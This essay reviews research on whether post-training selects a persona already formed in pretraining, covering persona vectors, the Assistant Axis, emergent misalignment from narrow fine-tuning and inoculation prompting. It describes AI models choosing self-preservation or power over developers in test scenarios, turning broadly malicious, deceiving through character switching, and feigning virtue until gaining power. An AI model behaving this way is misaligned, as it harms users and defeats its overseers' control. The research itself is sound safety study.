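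### Characters as directions in the network's activations

If post-training selects an existing character, the features that distinguish the Assistant from other characters should be present before post-training. Researchers look for these features in the network's activations, which at each layer are a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions.

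Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find a direction in this space that corresponds to a character trait. They prompted a model to display the trait and then to suppress it, averaged the activations in each case, and subtracted:

persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the habit of making things up. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The same vectors also track changes from fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples can shift along the evil direction, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026) because this is a more efficient solution than learning only the narrow behaviour.

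Chen and colleagues worked with models that had already been through post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, repeated the procedure at 17 points during the pretraining of the openly released OLMo-3-7B. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model say what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Usable vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness appeared after about 0.22% of training. Humour appeared much later and was still weak at the end. Vectors from early in pretraining worked on the finished assistant, even though the earliest ones pointed in quite different directions from their final versions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (identical directions score 1). Among the stages of post-training, direct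 preference optimisation suppressed the traits most. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. Their test supports that conclusion for four traits, but doesn't establish it for a whole character like the Assistant.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the whole character in models' activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions, or components, along which a set of points varies most. In all three models the main component ran from fantastical characters to professional ones. On a scale with the most extreme roles at 0 and 1, each model's default Assistant lay within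 0.03 of the professional end. On the next nine components it lay well inside the range. They define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activation of the default Assistant and that of all the roles, and it points in nearly the same direction as the main component.

Two tests connect the axis with pretraining. For Gemma, Lu and colleagues fed the role-playing answers to the pretrained version of the model and found almost identical components. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the post-trained model had written the answers, so part of the agreement could come from the text itself. The other test avoids this problem. They took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the activations of the pretrained versions, and had the pretrained models complete phrases such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the completions described therapists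 and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned agreeable traits, such as kindness, more often. The direction that marks the Assistant after post-training therefore already represented helpful people before it, and Lu and colleagues suggest that associations such as being an AI came later.

They also found that post-training only loosely keeps a model near this end of the axis. Conversations about coding kept the models there, while conversations with an emotionally distressed user, or about the model's own nature, moved them away. When prompts asked for a harmful persona, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. If training selects the persona target, it selects a default that a conversation can move the model away from.

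### Adding well-behaved and badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data

On the conditioning account, changing the AI characters in the pretraining text should change the Assistant that post-training starts from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

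They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of which favored an AI's power or survival over its developers' interests. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had held back.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
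| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-back scenarios suggests that the model learned something general about how AIs behave, not just the right answers to particular questions. All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of imitating sample answers followed by direct preference optimisation. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

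The results for badly behaved AIs fit simple conditioning less well. Adding examples of such AIs to the training data had no effect on the held-back scenarios, and after post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Simple conditioning predicts more misaligned choices, because a larger prior share of bad AIs should leave a larger share after the same evidence. Tice and colleagues suggest that plentiful examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also acknowledge that they trained each model only once, used two-option questions and did no reinforcement learning.

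A later experiment shows that the prior can be hard to see in a pretrained model's behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a model whose training included material about the desired persona from the start. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of agreement with the intended values, and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap appeared only after a form of post-training designed to tie the values to the persona. Sampling from a pretrained network may therefore be a poor way to estimate which Assistant will emerge after post-training.

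### Whether researchers see only the reused parts

Researchers find familiar features inside post-trained models, but those may be the only features they know how to find. Marks and colleagues raise this worry themselves and compare it to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. People can recognise features inherited from pretraining because they respond to ordinary text about ordinary subjects, but mechanisms that post-training built from scratch might not match any human concept. The design of the persona studies adds to the problem, because a researcher who has a model play 275 roles and compares the results will find directions that separate roles, whatever else the network contains. Lu and colleagues found that the components of this persona space accounted for between 19% and 34% of the variation in their models' activations during ordinary chats,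 and they think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

The best available reply comes from studies that compare a network before and after post-training without looking for personas. One such study, which Marks and colleagues cite, found that less than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Many of these concerned refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. The method therefore detected little new machinery, but it can miss some changes, and even a small share of features could have a large influence on behaviour.

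### Goals that belong to no character

Even if every reply comes from some character, something has to determine which character speaks. Marks and colleagues call this mechanism a router. They imagine a developer who trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch characters whenever the user seems to be losing interest. Each character would behave naturally and none would have the goal of keeping users engaged, but the system as a whole would pursue that goal.

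A router can also make a system deceptive without any character telling a lie. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The reuse argument doesn't settle which is simpler, because both use existing characters. A rule that says "for this topic, use Bob" may well be simpler than a new habit of lying.

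Marks and colleagues reply that a router would probably be simple compared with the characters it chooses between, might not work outside the situations it was trained on, and would have a goal that is predictable from its training. This makes it less alarming than the "masked shoggoth", a popular image of an alien agent that only pretends to be the Assistant. But a predictable goal can still be wrong, since a router trained on ratings might select whichever character the raters will like. The system would then have the rater-model target while looking like a collection of personas.

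Some evidence counts against the view that a single agent plays every character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a linear formula that predicts its preferences from its activations. They fitted the formula to the default Assistant, then applied it to other characters. An evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), yet the formula's predictions correlated positively with them (+0.24). The same direction in the activations therefore seems to partly represent the current character's preferences. They also looked for preferences that stayed constant across characters, as one might expect if a single agent played them all, and found no clear sign of any. However, they tested characters evoked by prompts, and could have missed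 a router that acted only rarely.

### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues report evidence that the Assistant's preferences can also influence what the model writes in the user's voice. They wrote a user's message announcing that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the assistant should do. If the coin landed heads, it would solve a problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and if it landed tails, it would write a program to help poison a city's water supply, which Claude strongly dislikes. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it as the user. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

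The bias held across 50 versions, which combined five liked and five disliked tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The pretrained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each side a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's character is not evidence about how a fair coin lands, so strict conditioning does not explain the change. The network may have acquired its own preferences that match the Assistant's, or it may have learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way. The Assistant's traits may also affect everything the network writes, in which case all the goals would still belong to the persona.

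*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) extends the experiment to models fine-tuned on bad replies to ordinary, harmless user messages in a narrow field. The fine-tuning reduced the bias towards the harmless task, and in some cases reversed it, although the training gave no direct evidence about how users behave. A separate measure of the Assistant's own preferences predicted which tasks would produce the largest bias. So what the network writes for the user changes when the Assistant's character changes. Leakage predicts this, but so do the other two explanations. The experiment counts mainly against a hidden agent whose preferences are independent of the Assistant's.

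### What longer reinforcement learning could change

The argument assumes that post-training is small relative to pretraining and that it rewards things characters do. Both conditions could weaken. The two-part code from the minimum description length principle shows how longer training could favor new machinery. Suppose that new machinery takes a million bits to specify, while an adapted character takes almost none but fits the training slightly worse, adding 0.01 bits per episode. The character gives the shorter total code for the first 100 million episodes. After that, its accumulated misfit exceeds the million bits it saved. These numbers are also invented, and reward is not literally a code length, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed saving set against a loss that grows with training.

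Marks and colleagues accept that longer and more intensive post-training might make assistants less like characters. They note that developers increased its scale substantially in 2025 and say their model did not seem to become a worse guide to behaviour, though this is an impression, not a measurement. They also see an opposing effect, because pretraining text now contains a lot about earlier chatbots, so each new network learns a fuller concept of an AI assistant that post-training can reuse. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about relying on personas to make superintelligent AI safe, is less optimistic and calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future.

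The measurements so far are hard to interpret. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) finds that after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, models' performance varies less with the persona a prompt assigns, but the models can be less faithful to that persona. A model told to solve mathematics problems as a kindergartener may sound less like one. This could mean that such training weakens the mechanisms for playing characters, or that it fixes the model more firmly in one character, the Assistant. In the OLMo models that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning on checkable answers changed the persona vectors' effects only marginally. Their open 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the much longer training runs at the largest laboratories.

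### Which helpful assistant

Even if the reuse argument is right and post-training does select a character, this rules out only an agent built from scratch, and neither of the other two targets has to be one. Predicting what a rater will approve of means simulating a person, so the rater-model target can use the same machinery. The goodness target can use it too, through a character who cares about what is good.

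As with the coffee plan, the result then depends on which helpful assistant training selects. A conscientious nurse, a waiter working for tips and a clerk who follows the manual would all shorten an email politely when asked. The nurse cares about the person in front of her, the waiter about being liked, and the clerk about neither. A network that simulates the waiter has in effect acquired the rater-model target, even though a persona produces every word. Reusing the machinery for simulating people makes all three simpler by the same amount, so it doesn't favor any of them.

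The Assistant Axis doesn't separate these characters either. Lu and colleagues found that in Qwen, an angel and a demon lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. The Assistant also differs somewhat between models, even though they were trained for broadly the same job. The traits closest to Gemma's Assistant were calm and methodical, and those closest to Llama's included diplomatic and supportive.

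In a comment on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reader suggests that if developers reward replies that sound virtuous, they may get a character who makes a show of virtue but doesn't care about the good. Such a character might behave well for years, then change course on gaining great power, with no change in its personality. To predict whether training selects that character or a sincere one, we would need to know which is more probable in the pretrained network and which training prompts they would answer differently. Pretraining makes both kinds available. The direction for sycophancy in OLMo-3 was usable within the first 0.22% of its training, so a flatterer is among the characters that post-training can easily reuse.

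## Experiments that compare broad and narrow fine-tuning solutions

If post-training can bring out a whole character, training on a narrow task might also bring out traits that the task never required. Researchers have observed broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, and they call it emergent misalignment. The experiments bear on simplicity because two solutions fit the training examples. A model trained on bad medical advice could become harmful in general, or it could give bad medical advice and otherwise stay as it was. Its behaviour outside medicine is evidence about which solution is simpler for the network.

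### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes called for enslaving humans. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but models fine-tuned on the correct answers did not. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

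In description-length terms, the narrow solution looks like the broad one with a condition attached:

L(narrow | θ) = bits for the bad behaviour + bits for "only on medical questions".

The broad solution is always shorter under this formula, but the formula applies only if a network builds the narrow behaviour by restricting a general trait. The network might instead change some of what it represents about medicine, without needing a general trait, so we need to measure which solution is shorter.

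### Forcing a model to learn the narrow solution

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update that preceded a 2026 conference paper with Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Soligo and Turner found it difficult to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned in other ways. They first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. When the bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. When they reduced it to about a twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all of the bad medical advice.

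They succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine directly. GPT-4o turned the medical examples into closely parallel ones in other fields, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. Training then minimised

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the other fields.

Cross-entropy is the average code length of the training answers under the model's predictions, as in the second part of the two-part code. The KL term is the same type of penalty as in human-feedback training, but here it applies only to the subjects where the model should not change.

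| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted to about one part in twelve | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The weight λ had to be large. With smaller values, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until Soligo and Turner scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to show. The comparisons below use only models that stayed narrow when scaled up. They cover three pairs of broad and narrow solutions, all in the middle of a 48-layer model: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

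### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and Turner call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared trained numbers. They multiplied each finished update by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions typically reached their lowest loss at a larger norm than the broad ones, and that loss was still higher than the broad solutions' loss.

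A stable solution is one that tolerates noise. They replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new update is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y is as long as x, then x′ is too, and only its direction has changed. In all three pairs, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε grew. They also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on bad medical advice. The models went back to the broad solution.

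Neither measure is in bits, but both have a natural translation. Suppose that Alice and Bob agree in advance that each trained number follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. At a fixed precision, stating an update w takes

L(w) = ‖w‖² / (2σ² ln 2) + a constant

bits, so a smaller norm means a shorter message. Stability affects the precision. If one solution still works when every number is off by 0.1, and another works only when they are within 0.01, Alice can save log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on each number of the first. Both translations make the broad solution shorter. They also depend on the chosen code, which is the difficulty that Grünwald warns about.

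According to a footnote to the update, the broad solution moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow solution did, on medical questions as well as general ones. A penalty on changes to output probabilities, which human-feedback training applies, would therefore favour the narrow solution, while a penalty on weight changes would favour the broad one.

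### Why the broad solution fits better

Simplicity arguments assume that the candidate solutions fit the data equally well, but in these experiments the broad solution had the lower loss. Some of this gap comes from the design, because the narrow models had to satisfy a second requirement, and adding a requirement can't lower the best loss available. The gap is still informative, because if an equally good narrow solution had been easy to reach, the added requirement would not have raised the loss.

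In the discussion below the update, one reader found it unsurprising that general malice is simpler but asked why it should also do better at giving bad medical advice. One of the researchers replied that the narrow model needs an internal gate that recognises medical questions, and that the gate's rare failures add heavily to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the broad model gives every word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per word. The narrow model gives nine words in ten a probability of 0.6, but its gate fails on the tenth, which gets a probability of 0.01. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.541, but its average loss is also higher, at 1.33 bits per word.

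The reader objected that language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The reader suggested instead that a more complicated policy has more bad versions to pass through, so training takes longer to reach a good one. If so, simplicity matters during training because the simpler candidate fits sooner, and the two candidates may never tie in practice even if they would after unlimited training. Soligo and Turner had not tested either explanation.

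Another commenter found the result unsurprising. GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned within a narrow field, and the commenter expected the equivalent of a two-sentence instruction to be easier to learn than a rule with a condition. The commenter doubted that the source of the data mattered in itself, and took the result mostly as evidence that a model has to learn very few "bits of personality" to produce such answers.

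### The toxic-persona feature

Soligo and Turner left open why pretrained models represent misalignment so broadly and efficiently. Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on characters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction has a recognisable meaning. Theirs learned 2.1 million directions, called features, from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They took the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad answers, and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.

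The strongest of these features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic-persona feature, responds most to text in which morally questionable characters speak. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the next strongest features concern sarcasm and satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad answers strengthens such characters because they make those answers more probable, and that this also brings out the characters' other behaviour. The persona selection model predicts this reuse of characters learned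 in pretraining, though an autoencoder trained on pretraining text is likely to find mainly features that pretraining produced.

Wang and colleagues also tested a training signal that carries less information. They trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in four fields, instead of giving it wrong answers to imitate. Unlike written answers, the grader's scores can't convey a writer's style. Training in many of the fields again produced broad misalignment, and the models' private reasoning sometimes mentioned a persona such as a "bad boy". Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The result also weakens another explanation they consider, that the bad answers used for imitation carry misalignment from the instruction given to the model that wrote them.

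In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the pretraining text behind persona features. Fine-tuning four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature for a harmful jailbreak persona produced a rate of 62%. The models' pretraining data is undisclosed, so they searched a million web pages instead for those that activated these features most. These pages were often about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on the human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment, even after they reformatted the pages as answers to questions. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages did, at a rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with up to 4.0% for pairs written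 from random pages under the same settings.

Vetter and colleagues tentatively suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers point to that persona efficiently. The evidence for the link to pretraining is correlational, because they did not add or remove any pages before pretraining. The pages may only resemble the source of the features. The effect also does not require synthetic text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers did too, but to a smaller extent, which suggests that some of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself.

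### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

Harmless traits can also generalize broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model took on a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects too. The examples fit both a narrow solution, "use obsolete bird names", and a broad one, "it is the nineteenth century". The broad solution also explains why the names are obsolete, and a model trained on old books has plenty of nineteenth-century writing to draw on.

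The effect was much weaker in open models, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) partly explain why in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 archaic answers, each to a request that began with the name Michael. At most 10% of the answers to general questions from Michael then showed the old-fashioned persona. When they added 20,000 examples to the original 600, in which James or Alice asked for a bird and received a name still in use, the rate for Michael rose from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen and reached 77.3% in Gemma, but stayed low for other names.

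Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model in which training prefers small weights. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the request for a bird be a signal of strength 3 and the name Michael a signal of strength 1, and let the two weighted signals have to add up to 1 whenever the answer is archaic:

3 × w_bird + 1 × w_Michael = 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy this are 0.3 and 0.1. The request contributes 0.9 of the total and the name 0.1, so a question from Michael about anything else barely triggers the persona. The new examples contain the request without the archaic answer, which forces w_bird to zero and w_Michael to 1. The sum of squared weights rises from 0.1 to 1, which is now the smallest sum that fits the examples.

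In these small models, training on the archaic examples alone led to the narrow solution, and the broad one became the simplest only after examples with no archaic names were added. Which kind of solution is simpler depends on the model and on the rest of the training set.

### Changing what the same answers imply

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, kept the bad answers in the training data but put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait in front of each example. They removed the instruction when they tested the model. In a toy experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals often but still answered in English.

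For emergent misalignment, they used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, examples of cheating on tests, or answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The meaning of the instruction mattered. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

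Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change as a whole. The calculation for characters shows why that could happen. Suppose a malicious assistant would give a certain bad answer with probability 0.5 and an ordinary assistant with probability 0.01. One example then favours the malicious assistant by 50 to 1, and three favour it by 125,000 to 1. If the prompt includes an instruction to be malicious, an ordinary assistant that follows instructions might give the answer with probability 0.4. Three examples then favour the malicious assistant by only about 2 to 1. The instruction makes the ordinary character a better explanation of the same answers, without changing the description length of either character.

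Inoculation prompting has limits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts often fail to bring out the trait in a model before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refuses, and cites earlier evidence that prompts which bring it out more strongly also inoculate better. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts, including "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. Clarke and colleagues produced a similar failure by mixing in the model's own normal answers, which helped tie the misalignment to the inoculation prompt. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on examples of cheating under an inoculation prompt, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. The figure was 15.7% when such examples made up 20% of the data and normal answers made up the rest.

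How far a trait spreads also depends on the persona the model seems to take on while learning it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers gave a model a persona in the prompt, such as a competitor, and first trained it to write generic text under that prompt as it would by default. They then trained it to cheat under the same prompt. A measure of how confined the cheating was to that context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. The model had learned to cheat as a character close to the default Assistant, and the cheating largely carried over to the Assistant.

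### Challenges from 2026

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the effect survives repeated reversal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced broad misalignment. Forty safe examples then removed most of it, and the final stage did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

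The artefact therefore affects the apparent ease of realignment, not the original misalignment. It calls for caution about similar results, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that about 120 examples of secure code realigned GPT-4o. It may also affect measurements of efficiency, because the loss on written answers also falls when a model matches their length and tone. Rao and colleagues also found no sudden turn in the adapter's weights that consistently coincided with misalignment, although earlier work had reported one.

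Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different route through training could lead to a better-behaved solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered it. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also behaved better on general questions. With at least 200 test questions, the largest behavioural advantage in such a pair was between about 1 and 4 points on a 100-point scale, and runs with lower loss generally behaved worse. This agrees with Soligo and Turner, whose narrow solution had a higher loss and did not last without the penalty. However, this is a null result from one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may have ended in different solutions that were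 all misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the two-solution picture. Li, Dai and colleagues used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model's answers after fine-tuning were less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, so the "broad" solution weakens with distance. Changing the format while keeping the content, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

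Li and colleagues also dispute that misalignment has one general direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. So "be evil" may be several solutions, each an easy way to fit a different kind of data.

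They also conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona, because models told to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and harm. The average correlations, −0.08 for prompted models and −0.75 for fine-tuned ones, support this. But the four models differed widely, and in Olmo the correlation was almost the same for the prompted persona (−0.66) as for fine-tuning (−0.65). A persona that fine-tuning had attached more firmly to some contexts than to others would also weaken with distance, so the result is mainly evidence against a complete switch of character.

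Other measurements suggest that the spread follows a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trait appears inside and outside the training field. On a suitable scale, the two rates fall on roughly one line across five models and various fine-tuning set-ups. Training only the early layers could make the trait spread more than full training did, and training only the deep layers made it spread less, so breadth depends partly on which layers change. All of these figures rely on another model to judge the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that misalignment rates can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability.

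### From bad advice to human ratings

These experiments support the premise that some solutions can be simpler than others for a pretrained model, and that the difference can affect what training produces. They do not show which of the three targets (good conduct, approval or the Assistant's character) is simplest. The broad solution drops a condition that the narrow one keeps, whereas all three targets apply to every prompt. A preference for unconditional behaviour would count against a mixture such as "be frank about arithmetic and flattering about business plans", but it would not favour any of the three targets over the others.

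The training signal also differs from human feedback. Most of the models learned by imitating bad answers, and each answer was evidence about what sort of character would write it. The reinforcement-learning experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to human feedback, but its grader was designed to reward wrong answers. Ratings on ordinary prompts, by contrast, don't distinguish the three targets.

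The method applies to human-feedback training more readily than the results do. An experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same ratings for ordinary prompts, while also training one to answer prompts like the coffee plan frankly and the other to answer them as raters would like. Comparing the size and stability of the two updates would again require a choice of units, but the reversion test would not. For that test, the experimenter would remove the coffee-plan examples, continue training on ordinary ratings alone, and see whether either model drifted towards the other's answers.

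## The argument that a general concept of goodness is cheapest

Training on bad medical advice made models harmful in general more readily than it made them harmful about medicine alone. If bad conduct can act as one broad trait, perhaps good conduct can too. Rewarding thousands of good answers might then produce a model that aims at good conduct in general, because one general aim is shorter to describe than thousands of particular ones. For this to happen, the pretrained model must have a usable concept of goodness, and training must attach behaviour to that concept rather than a similar one.

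### Why a predictive model would learn the concept

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values. But to find the values in the simulation, someone would still have to specify which patterns of molecules count as values. Wentworth calls this correspondence between values and patterns in the model the values' embedding, and he thinks specifying it is the hard part. Finding the trees in a simulated forest poses the same problem. But in real networks trained only to predict, a single neuron, or a direction in the activations of a few neurons, can respond to trees, which makes the embedding of "tree" simple.

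He explains this by calling the concept of a tree a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference on the other side of a field, because the random motion of the air wipes out their effects. A network has too little capacity to pass every molecule's position from one step of a calculation to the next, so it passes on the summary. The summary's contents depend more on the world than on the network, which would explain why networks of quite different designs learn the same concept.

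Wentworth expects human beings to be a natural abstraction for the same reason, with values as one part of the summary, much as a branching pattern is one part of the summary of a tree. The haphazard way evolution produced human values doesn't rule this out, since it produced trees the same way. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, ends up with a simple embedding of human values. There is a further reason to expect one in language models. People constantly describe each other's conduct in writing as fair, cruel or kind, and a network that can't determine which word fits will predict their writing badly.

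The next step is training. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for their values, but it may be so noisy that the values themselves fit it just as well. A model that already has a simple embedding of human values can then score well by using it. This requires data good enough to point towards values but too poor for the model to learn how the labels were produced, and Wentworth is not sure that any data meets both conditions. He puts the chance of this step at 10–20% if the first one holds, and the chance of the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The failure he most expects is that developers try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, which also keeps systems that only look good.

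### One concept against a list of rules

A small calculation shows why a general concept can be cheap. Suppose the ratings cover 1,024 kinds of situation, and in each one the model can respond in eight ways. A table that lists the rewarded response for every situation takes 3 bits per entry, or 3,072 bits. Now suppose that the model has a concept of good conduct, that a 30-bit pointer picks it out, and that it gives the rewarded response in all but 24 situations. Each exception takes 10 bits to name the situation and 3 to name the response, so the total is

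30 + 24 × 13 = 342 bits,

apart from a few bits to mark where the list of exceptions ends. The concept also gives an answer in the 1,025th situation, where the table has no entry.

The saving depends on varied training and on the concept fitting well. If the ratings covered only eight situations, the table would take 24 bits, fewer than the pointer alone. With 234 exceptions out of 1,024, the concept and the table would take the same number of bits.

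But the calculation compares goodness only with a rulebook. "What the raters would approve" and "what the Assistant would do" are also single concepts, each with a pointer. Compression is a reason to expect varied training to produce some general aim, but it doesn't indicate which of the three.

### The complexity of human values

The best-known objection to the claim that goodness is a simple target is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In his parable, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would grant the wish, but the person also wants her alive and unburned. A longer wish would still leave out other things that matter. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but he sees no reason for it to be short. In a note added in 2024,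 he says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which affects how much information has to get into a superintelligence for it to want the right things. He never doubted that a superintelligence could understand them.

Proponents reply that complexity should be measured relative to the pretrained model. If the model already represents human values, training only needs to add a pointer to that representation, however complex the values are.

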